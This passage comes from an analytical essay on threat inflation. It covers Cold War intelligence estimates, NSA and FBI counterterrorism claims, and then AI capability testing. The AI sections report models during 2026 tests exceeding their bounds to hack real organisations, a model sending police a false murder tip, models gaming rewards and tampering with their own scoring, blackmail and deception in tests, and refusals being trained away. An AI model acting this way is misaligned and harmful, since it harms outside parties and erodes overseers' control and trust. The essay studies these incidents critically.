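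All of this assumes that false alarms do little harm. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes how American intelligence officers made that assumption during the Cold War. They thought underestimating the Soviet Union could lead to defeat, while overestimating it would "only bring over insurance". Garthoff objects that they ignored how the Soviet Union might react to the forces the United States built in response to overestimates. If such a reaction made a false alarm ten times as harmful, the threshold in the first example would rise from 1 percent to about 9 percent.

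### The missile gap

A forecast of how many weapons a country will have is easier to check, because someone can eventually count them. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union might have 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and as many as 500 by mid-1961. Newspapers and politicians began to talk of a "missile gap".

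By 1960 the agencies no longer agreed about the Soviet long-range attack programme. Their formal estimate that August, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, set out three possible programmes and recorded which one each agency believed in. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the corresponding figures for mid-1961.

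| Agency | Interest in a large Soviet missile force | Estimate for mid-1961 | Estimate for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | Strong, since it ran the US bombers and ICBMs | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | None in weapons | 150 | 400 |
| Navy | Mixed, since it was building missile submarines | 50 | 200 |
| Army | Weak, since ICBMs competed with it for money | 50 | 200 |
| Later count | | 4 | Levelled off at 209 in 1963–65 |

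The Air Force had the most to gain from a large Soviet missile threat, and it gave the highest estimates and was slow to lower them. By September 1961, satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, and the other agencies had cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force still believed there had been about 50 that summer. A later estimate, also published by the Office of the Historian, counted only four launchers for the first-generation missile, which was too cumbersome to deploy widely.

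But budget interest explains less of the mistake than the ranking suggests. The CIA was not seeking money for missiles, yet its figure for mid-1961 was 146 too high, about three quarters of the Air Force's error of 196. The State Department's intelligence bureau, which had no weapons to fund either, placed the Soviet programme between those two agencies' figures. The Navy could have used a large Soviet force to argue for its submarines, which were harder to hit than airfields, yet it gave one of the lowest estimates.

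In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* (1986), the interviewer asked Stoertz, who had worked on these estimates at the CIA, whether the services had simply seen what they wanted to see. Stoertz thought that most of the officers were sincere. When the Soviet Union paused its missile tests for a long time after the first successes, Air Force analysts thought it was preparing to deploy the missile, while the CIA suspected technical trouble. An officer from the Strategic Air Command, which operated the American bombers, was convinced that any large country would sensibly want a big missile force, and Stoertz said it took a lot of evidence to shake such convictions.

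His account is believable, especially since nobody could search enough of the Soviet Union before 1961 to show the missiles were not there. But it doesn't fully clear the Air Force, which may have attracted and promoted people who already believed in long-range weapons.

Politicians and contractors added to the alarm. Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, accused the Eisenhower administration of lowering the intelligence figures to help balance the budget. He and Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the maker of the American Atlas missile, told the CIA's director about Soviet tests that had supposedly been kept from him. The agency investigated and found no sign of them. John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1960 campaign. According to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, he suggested on tape as president that the Eisenhower administration,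 the generals and the Democrats had all spread the idea.

The agencies then made the opposite mistake and underestimated Soviet forces. In 1964 they predicted that the Soviet Union would have between 400 and 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1970. The Air Force dissented and predicted 600 to 900. The actual number was 1,371. A service that always exaggerated the threat to protect its budget would hardly have made even its highest estimate more than 450 launchers too low.

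### Team B

Critics of the CIA had reason to complain about these underestimates. Members of a board that advised President Ford on intelligence thought the agency had become complacent about the Soviet Union, and in 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, agreed to let outsiders examine the same secret evidence. Two groups studied technical questions. A third, led by the historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and became known as Team B.

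Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that the team's organisers picked analysts known for a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat. The team had twelve weeks to determine whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more threatening than the official estimates suggested, and it concluded that they were.

| Team B in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | It had 235 |
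| It would field a mobile system for shooting down missiles | It did not |
| It might upgrade its SS-20 missiles to intercontinental range | It upgraded none |
| The needs of the civilian economy were unlikely to limit its strategic forces | It had just slowed the growth of military spending, and did not speed it up again for nine years |
| Within ten years it might expect enough superiority to challenge the West directly | Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament |

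Team B also treated missing evidence as a bad sign. US intelligence had found no indication that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without sound. According to Garthoff, the team considered this ominous. If finding a weapon and failing to find it both count as evidence of danger, no observation can lower the estimate of the threat.

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. He had worked on the CIA's estimates and later on arms control, so he was not neutral, but the number of bombers does not depend on his opinion. The team had some valid points. It accused the CIA of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, and Garthoff himself blames this habit for several underestimates. The team also cited new evidence that the Soviet military budget for 1970 had been twice as large as US intelligence believed. The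 National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat.

The way the organisers chose Team B's members explains the panel's errors better than a wish for a larger budget, since the members had no agency to protect and the panel disbanded after its report. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) found that the panel's composition had predetermined the outcome. Senator Gary Hart went further in a separate statement, calling the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to obtain a bleaker estimate. The committee still approved of outside reviews and thought the two technical panels had done useful work, but it recommended that future panels include a broader range of opinion.

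### Fifty-four plots

Sometimes an agency exaggerates its own successes instead of the enemy's strength. After the September 2001 attacks, the NSA began collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, including who called whom and when, but not what they said. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in June 2013, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency's surveillance had helped to disrupt 54 terrorist plots or other activities.

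The figure of 54 covered two programmes, one that collected phone records and one that collected the communications of foreigners abroad. The second had contributed to most of the cases. In October Alexander agreed, under questioning by Senator Patrick Leahy, that not all of the 54 were plots and that only 13 had any connection to the United States. The government claimed that phone records had helped in 12 cases.

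The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had the security clearances to examine the 12 cases. Medine (2014), who chaired the board, describes it in *Statement of David Medine* as an independent agency within the executive branch. Courthouse News reported that the board's January 2014 report did not find "a single instance" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. In one case the records had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. A review group appointed by President Obama had already concluded that investigators could have obtained the useful records through ordinary court orders.

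EPIC's *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014) says the board unanimously found that the programme had not proved useful in identifying unknown terrorists or plots. But two of the board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, filed dissents, which Free Government Information lists with the board's report. They opposed ending the programme and gave more weight to what it might do in future.

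Defenders of the NSA programme had a point, because a few years without a success can't show that a safeguard is worthless. A programme expected to stop one attack every 20 years would have about a 70 percent chance of going seven years without stopping any. On that reasoning, the NSA should have defended the programme as insurance against a rare event. Instead, it cited dozens of successes that mostly belonged to a different programme, and outsiders could not discover this until someone with access to the files had looked.

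Agencies do sometimes give up programs. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015 and replaced it with a system in which phone companies kept the records. The new system cost about $100 million over four years and led to one significant investigation. The NSA shut it down in 2019, even though the Trump administration asked Congress to preserve the legal authority for it.

### Terrorism stings

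In a sting, an informant or undercover agent befriends a suspect, discusses an attack with him, and often supplies a fake bomb or a disabled weapon. The police arrest him when he tries to use it. The case counts as a plot that the FBI stopped, although the plot might not have existed without the FBI.

The journalist Trevor Aaronson examined 508 defendants in federal terrorism cases for the magazine Mother Jones in 2011. Informants played some part in nearly half of the cases. Stings accounted for 158 defendants (31 percent), and an informant had led the plot in the cases of 49 defendants (about 10 percent). A 2014 report by Human Rights Watch and Columbia Law School put the share of stings at almost 30 percent.

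These percentages depend heavily on which cases one counts. The 508 defendants came from a Justice Department list that included people convicted of immigration offences or of lying to investigators, who had not necessarily planned any violence. Aaronson found that all but three of the previous decade's best-known plots to attack targets in the United States were stings. Critics can therefore cite this research to say that the FBI helped to create nearly all of the major plots, while defenders can cite it to say that the FBI's informants led only a tenth of the cases.

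Researchers disagree about what would have happened in foiled terrorist plots without the informants. John Mueller, who has studied more than 100 such plots, thinks most of the plotters could have done little harm on their own. In Newburgh, New York, an informant offered a man $250,000 to take part in an attack. The judge said the government had come up with the crime and provided the means, and in 2023 she ordered the release of three of the four men convicted.

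The FBI replies that it targets people who are already willing to kill. By 2014, no defendant in a federal terrorism case since the 2001 attacks had won an acquittal by arguing entrapment, but that defence usually fails if the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime, even if he was incapable of it. Some killers also need little skill. The man who murdered 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016 used guns he had bought legally. The FBI had previously investigated him, using informants, and closed the case.

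The FBI can use stings to produce evidence of the threat that justifies its counterterrorism budget, and some offices have plausibly done so. The case for this would be much stronger if offices under more pressure to report arrests turned out to run more stings against people who posed little danger.

### Who wants the threat to look large?

Friedman thinks elected leaders are the main source of threat inflation. The United States is so secure that few of its foreign policies affect the safety of people at home, but leaders find it easier to sell a policy if they present it as protection. The military services, contractors and districts with bases that benefit from the policy then help promote the threat, and the scattered taxpayers who pay for the policy seldom organise to dispute the threat. The political scientist Jeffrey Cavanaugh also emphasises the interests of elected leaders.

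Team B, the 1960 election campaign and the Reagan administration's use of figures on Soviet defence spending all support this view. From 1976, US intelligence estimated that Soviet defence spending was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year. In 1982, CIA analysts found that the true rate had been about 2 percent and that spending on weapons had barely grown. Garthoff writes that when the new figures reached Congress in 1983, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and his colleagues stopped mentioning the subject.

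Friedman expects agencies to inflate threats too, especially those with a single mission, such as the Air Force. He expects the CIA to be more accurate than the services because its mission is to provide accurate intelligence. In the missile gap, he was right about the Air Force, but the CIA's estimates were less accurate than those of the Army, which had an interest in a low figure. An agency with no stake may therefore be less useful than a rival with the opposite stake. Friedman sees some hope that one service will correct another's exaggerations to protect its own share of the budget, but he doubts that this happens often, because agencies and legislators can usually avoid a fight when budgets are growing.

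Mueller argues that the pressure comes mainly from the public. The share of Americans who named terrorism as the country's most important problem rose from zero to 46 percent overnight in September 2001. About 60 percent then worried that they or a family member might become a victim. That share fell to around 40 percent by the end of the year and was still near that level in 2021, even though officials had become less alarmist, news coverage had declined, and Islamist terrorists had killed only about five people a year in the United States. Fear of domestic communists also lasted for decades after the press lost interest. Mueller says officials would expect to be punished for trying to calm these fears, though he thinks they exaggerate that risk.

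The polls are good evidence that fear can persist without constant warnings from officials, but weaker evidence that officials did not help create it, since the warnings were most frequent in the first few years, when people were forming their views. Public fear can't explain the missile estimates, which were secret and which the services disputed among themselves. Mueller's argument is strongest for counterterrorism spending after 2001, which he puts at more than $2 trillion within the United States. He calculates that the measures would have had to prevent about three attacks on the scale of 11 September every four years to be worth the cost.

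The remaining possibility is honest error. Friedman suspects that scholars blame misperception too often, because doing so makes their own advice seem valuable and offends no powerful institution. One way to test for honest error is to check whether the mistakes run in both directions. In Garthoff's list of lesser mistakes about Soviet forces in the 1950s, US intelligence overestimated submarines, aircraft carriers and fighters, but underestimated medium bombers, uranium production and the growth of military spending.

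A CIA review of the estimates made between 1974 and 1986 covered 17 new or modernised Soviet weapon systems. The estimates overstated the first deployment of ten of them and understated only one. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least ten of the eleven being too high would be about 0.6 percent. But the same agencies made all of the estimates, so the errors were not independent. One honest mistake, such as always assuming that Soviet factories would keep to schedule, could have produced the whole pattern. The review is therefore good evidence of a bias towards alarm, but it does not show whether budgets, politics or habit caused it.

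### Calm estimates and missed warnings

Intelligence agencies have often been less alarmed about threats than the governments they serve. The CIA's 1982 spending figures weakened the administration's case for a larger defence budget. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US intelligence wrongly reported that the country had chemical and biological weapons, but the CIA was far more doubtful than the White House that Iraq and al-Qaeda were cooperating. An agency that only wanted to make threats look as large as possible would have endorsed both claims.

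Agencies have also failed to warn of real dangers. In September 1962 American intelligence agencies unanimously concluded that the Soviet Union would probably not put long-range missiles in Cuba. American spy planes photographed the missiles there the following month. Friedman's theory can explain some such failures, since he expects agencies to neglect threats that would require them to work in a new way. It doesn't explain the Cuban mistake very well, because these agencies had spent years studying Soviet missiles.

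The CIA warned about al-Qaeda before 11 September 2001. The official commission on the attacks found that the president's daily intelligence briefings had included more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden between January and 10 September. One, on 6 August, was headlined "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". Most of the specific threats that summer pointed to targets abroad, and none gave the date or method of the attack, so the warnings were less clear than they seem in hindsight. Some officials doubted them. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, who had served on Team B's advisory panel twenty-five years earlier, wondered whether bin Laden was only trying to study American reactions.

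The FBI had also asked for more counterterrorism money that year, and the attorney general turned down its appeal on 10 September. The FBI stood to gain from a larger budget, but anyone who had dismissed its concern for that reason would have been wrong about the threat.

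## AI tests that create the hazard they measure

AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model that declines to help with an attack may still be capable of helping. To find out what it can do, developers test versions that refuse less often or not at all. They then have the hazard on their own computers, much as a laboratory that tests anthrax vaccines has live anthrax in the building.

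A model's refusals can hide much of what it is able to do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its model gpt-oss on a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, covering the stages of making a biological weapon. The model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained the refusals away and added training in biology, the model did better than human experts. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many freely available models, so a developer that tested only the version that refuses would learn little about what an attacker could do.

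### What the tests leave behind

The most common kind of dangerous-capability research is the capability test, in which a model tries to do something harmful in a practice setting, such as breaking into a simulated company network. The test produces a benchmark, the solutions and a record of what the model did, but it can also produce new means of attack. When the security firm Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model discovered several zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in widely used software and mobile devices, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The tester must then decide, as the NSA does, whether to report a flaw or keep it secret.

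Developers also fine-tune models for harm, which means giving a finished model further training in a dangerous skill. This leaves them with a more dangerous model, the training data, and staff who know how to repeat the work.

Other researchers train models to misbehave in order to study the causes. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 tasks from its own training programme, all of them tasks where models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model then attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with the scoring of its own work and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model misbehaved less, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can make it dangerous in other ways, and Anthropic could hardly have obtained it without making such a model.

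Some experiments change only the story a model is given. In one, Claude kept raising the alarm about a failed safety test after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported that such staged scenarios raise questions about company incentives and what the findings can prove. The lead researcher said the scenarios still exposed serious gaps in control. These experiments leave behind mostly text, which may end up in later models' training data.

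### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and alter them. Because the company could not take the model back once it was released, it tried to find out beforehand how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then altered gpt-oss as this attacker would to make it more dangerous.

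For biology, the researchers rewarded the model for answering dangerous questions, trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They compared the results with those of o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

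The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of four biology benchmarks and did worse on the other three. In further tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1. The altered model was still much worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking training made almost no difference. Scores on the professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and in more realistic practice networks neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints.

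OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach the High level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company released gpt-oss but not the altered versions.

OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so it had an incentive to find little danger, unlike an agency that gains by exaggerating a threat. The team gave harmful training to gpt-oss but not to rivals' models, which worked against that incentive by making gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But the team may have underestimated what a determined attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and they had not restored the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had removed before training.

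Wallace and colleagues also gave extra weight to how much gpt-oss added to the danger from models that people could already download. This is reasonable for a single release, but ten releases that each raise a danger score by three points raise it by thirty in total, though no single release would have looked like a large step. They raised this problem themselves and recommended also considering the absolute level of risk.

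OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data in gpt-oss's training as a safeguard, but the study also found that the model did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut. A test of refusals would not have shown how little effect the safeguard had.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 several companies' tests harmed outsiders. Models left the test setting and entered real systems belonging to other organisations.

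The best-documented case began with an OpenAI test of how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack. Between 11 and 13 July the models got into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's security team noticed and stopped the intrusion. The company announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The two companies linked the breach to OpenAI's models the next day, and OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July.

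OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to stop the tests. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from the same series of tests, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July the company took a compromised internal system offline, but resumed its hacking tests two days later. The first announcement from OpenAI (2026) did not mention the June alert. In its later technical report, OpenAI described the alert and acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

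OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six, across three incidents, in which Claude had broken into real organisations. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software that a model had published online ran on 15 real systems. The first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The six runs amount to about one in 23,500, but four of them were repeats of one badly designed exercise, so the rate is a poor guide to how often models would do this elsewhere.

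In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had written that it believed the systems were simulated. In September the company disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed, and now thought that Claude had disregarded good evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

Anthropic's October disclosure involved a more ordinary test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks to perform on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported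 that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

| Incident | Who noticed first | When it happened | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three | Anthropic | From April | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth | Anthropic | January | 9 September |
| False tip to police | Anthropic | 18 July | 9 October |

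Meta announced in August that one of its models had hacked another company, and blamed an error by its testing partner, according to CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* reported that the partner was Irregular, which had also been the partner in Anthropic's first three cases. Using outside testers therefore did not give the two companies independent protection. Google confirmed in September that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, The Indian Express reported.

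OpenAI shut down the unreleased model and related models, rebuilt the affected systems and tightened controls, which slowed its research somewhat. Anthropic paused its hacking tests and some of its training, added monitoring that can stop a run in progress, and set conditions for outside testers. After the false tip, it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

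There is no sign that any of these companies wanted an intrusion. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no AI products to sell, reported an incident in its own testing of Claude in August, so such failures can happen without commercial pressure. But the harm fell mainly on outsiders, and pausing tests can delay a company that is rushing to release its next model. Both facts give the company a reason to do too little about containment, much as the organisations at Pirbright put off paying for their shared drains.

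### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Harmful fine-tuning resembles the experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets, since in both, researchers make something more dangerous to learn how dangerous it could become. But a flu virus that infects one laboratory worker can spread around the world, whereas a model needs powerful computers to run on. In the three incidents it reported in July, Anthropic found no case of Claude copying itself elsewhere. So there is no reason to expect an escaped model to kill on the scale estimated for an escaped flu virus, unless it could keep itself running outside the company or someone used its answers to start an epidemic. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) recommends that testers concentrate on the danger of a model helping someone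 start an epidemic, because there may be little chance of stopping a pandemic once it starts.

A company can also delete a model, though not always at once. OpenAI had reported the shutdown of the whole family of models by 23 July, then found another version on 29 July. Deletion also does little good if others can make a similar model. OpenAI kept the hazardous version of gpt-oss in-house, but anyone with enough skill and money can make a similar one from the public weights. Pannu and colleagues describe a similar case in biology. The developers of an open genome model left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data, and within weeks other scientists had added such viruses back.

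Journals published the ferret experiments in full, whereas Wallace and colleagues described their methods only in general terms to avoid helping attackers. That was sensible, but the same secrecy lets a company know about an accident long before the victim does. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act may not correct this. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require developers to report certain serious events only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger, but the bill would probably not have required OpenAI to report it.

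Hardly anyone would pay for a more contagious flu virus, but many companies would pay for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because they can use it to fix their own software. This weakens the comparison, since developers would build the skill even if they never tested for danger. It also means that safety tests and product development may require much the same work, so outsiders will find it hard to tell which one a given experiment served.

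The last difference is whether the danger would have appeared anyway. Nobody knows whether H5N1 would have become able to spread through the air between mammals without the ferret experiments. By contrast, OpenAI's models could already hack before the July test. Epoch AI argues that earlier benchmarks had shown that frontier models could carry out such an attack. The gpt-oss study supports this view, because extra training in hacking added little to what the model could already do.

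Open-weight models may eventually catch up too. Epoch AI cites an estimate that one of them matched Anthropic models released four to seven months earlier, though the newest closed models had improved so suddenly that their lead may be longer. Even a few months would matter if defenders used the time to fix flaws.

But test conditions can make models more likely to use their existing hacking skills without permission. After the breach, OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. Anthropic's model trained to cheat is closer to the ferret virus, because researchers gave it new dangerous tendencies. Even so, the training tasks were real ones that might have produced similar behaviour by accident.

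### When warnings become training data

Writing about dangerous AI might make AI more dangerous. Language models are trained on huge amounts of text, including research papers, news and fiction about AI systems that deceive or attack people. If a model learns from this text how an AI is expected to behave, it may behave that way.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the text about AI that a model is trained on affects how it behaves. The researchers trained four models from scratch that differed only in that text. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total and showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Each model then had to choose between a good and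 a bad action in thousands of situations. About two thirds of these were similar to situations in the invented documents, and the rest tested whether any effect carried over to new ones.

| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 percent | 40 percent |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 percent | 22 percent |
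| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51 percent | 40 percent |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9 percent | 6 percent |

The experiment is good evidence that text about AI can affect a model's choices, because nothing else about the training differed. It doesn't show that safety researchers are to blame. The filter removed fiction and news as well as research, and the extra documents about bad behaviour had no effect on situations they did not cover. Those documents also came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or word fragments, roughly as much text as 400,000 research papers of 10,000 words each. About a tenth of that amount had a larger effect when the researchers added it near the end of this first stage of training, but that is still some 40,000 papers.

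Commercial models also go through later training that teaches them to be helpful and safe. After a simple version of this, the model trained on extra bad examples made fewer bad choices than the one trained only on ordinary text, possibly because behaviour that a model has clearly learned is easier to train away. But when the researchers added the bad examples late, some of the harm persisted. The model trained on good examples still did best. When both were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it made bad choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model.

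These models were far smaller than commercial ones and answered two-option questions rather than acting in the world. The researchers had the resources to train each model only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. But Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about a commercial model. It blamed Claude's attempts at blackmail in earlier tests on internet text that portrays AI as evil, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

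If the effect holds for larger models, it is a weak argument for keeping quiet about the dangers of AI. Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and it lowered average scores on general ability tests by only two to four percentage points. Tice and colleagues also published their invented documents, including those about AI behaving badly, so developers who collect training data from the internet may want to filter those out.

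### What the tests have prevented

Tests have led companies to hold back models and add safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests, Reuters reported. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their most capable hacking models. Epoch AI thinks such models have so far done more for defence than for attack, probably because of these limits, and cites a large increase in the number of serious software flaws disclosed and fixed.

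Checks during training have also caught problems early. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after the model began gaming its rewards. In April the company stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for faults, including some that rewarded cheating.

The tests have also failed in important ways. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misconduct as serious as that in the hacking incidents. When it later simulated the worst incident, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The false murder tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which, according to The Jerusalem Post, was the first Claude model to stop blackmailing people in tests and had a perfect score on that set of evaluations.

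Nobody knows how many attacks the tests have prevented, but the harm they are known to have caused is small compared with that of an ordinary large cyberattack. Suppose all the incidents of 2026 cost $40 million, which is only a guess, and WannaCry cost $4 billion. The tests would then be worth the $40 million if they lowered the chance of one attack like WannaCry by one percentage point.

This is a strong case for testing, but it doesn't excuse the accidents. Anthropic believes its hacking incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been isolated as intended. If that is right, the companies could have learned almost everything they did from these tests without harming anyone.

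## AI companies that warn about their own products

The companies whose models escaped from tests in 2026 also warn that AI could escape human control altogether. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 because they worried about safety. Their company is a public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a purpose besides profit. It pays for its safety work by selling AI models. It earns more when those models can do more, so its income depends on advancing the technology whose dangers it was founded to reduce.

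### The case for working at the frontier

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the size of the danger from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it. Several companies and countries can build AI, he reasons, so one careful company could not prevent its development by abstaining. If that company takes part, it can publish safety methods for others to copy, and its good practices attract staff whom its rivals also want. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always take more interest in that practice afterwards. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

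OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed in November 2026, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and also says that human control requires limits on how capable AI becomes.

Amodei admits a tension. A company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead of them, but by staying ahead it speeds up the whole field. Suppose that without the company the chance of a catastrophe would be 10 percent. If its example makes everyone more careful and removes a fifth of the risk, the chance falls to 8 percent. If the faster race then adds a quarter, the chance is back at 10 percent. In general, a company that removes a share s of the risk and then adds a share a to what remains makes the world safer only if

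(1 − s)(1 + a) < 1

Amodei's story about recruits is some evidence that s is above zero. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. That is evidence about the company's priorities, but not about a, because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic.

It is also hard to tell from the argument when a company should stop. If a company builds AI because someone less careful would otherwise lead, that reason holds however dangerous AI becomes, as long as its rivals continue. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that the company had removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks.

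### How a warning might pay

Critics have proposed several theories of how a company could gain by calling its own product dangerous, and each makes different predictions. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, describes "existential risk" as Anthropic's marketing department. Others think the companies are trying to secure rules that only large firms can afford to follow, shift public concern from present harms to the future, or impress investors.

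| How the warning would pay | What we should then see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It advertises the product's power | Warnings about abilities that customers want | Warnings about faults that put customers off |
| It leads to rules that favour large companies | Support for rules that cost rivals more | Support for rules that bind the company itself |
| It distracts from present harms | Silence about those harms | Warnings that publicise them |
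| It raises capital | Warnings before share sales, and pleased investors | Warnings that frighten investors |

### A dangerous skill for sale

The advertising theory fits Claude Mythos well. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public because Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software so that they could fix flaws in their software first. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and planned to charge for use beyond that. A bank that reads that a model can break into almost anything has good reason to want that model to check the bank's systems.

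If Anthropic's warning about Mythos was an advertisement, we might expect it to be exaggerated. The maintainer of curl was unimpressed by the model, but Glasswing found thousands of flaws in other software. Anthropic must have lost some sales by restricting the model, though exclusivity can make a product more attractive. The same announcement might have come from either an honest company or a cynical one.

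Warnings about disobedient models are more informative because they are poor advertising, since no customer wants such a model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, gave the alignment tests as the reason, and The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters. But the delay was short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and a dangerous model that deceives its users is also a bad product. The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back a model when safety and commercial interests partly agree. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a dangerous model that customers loved.

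### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and he denied that they were a "marketing stunt".

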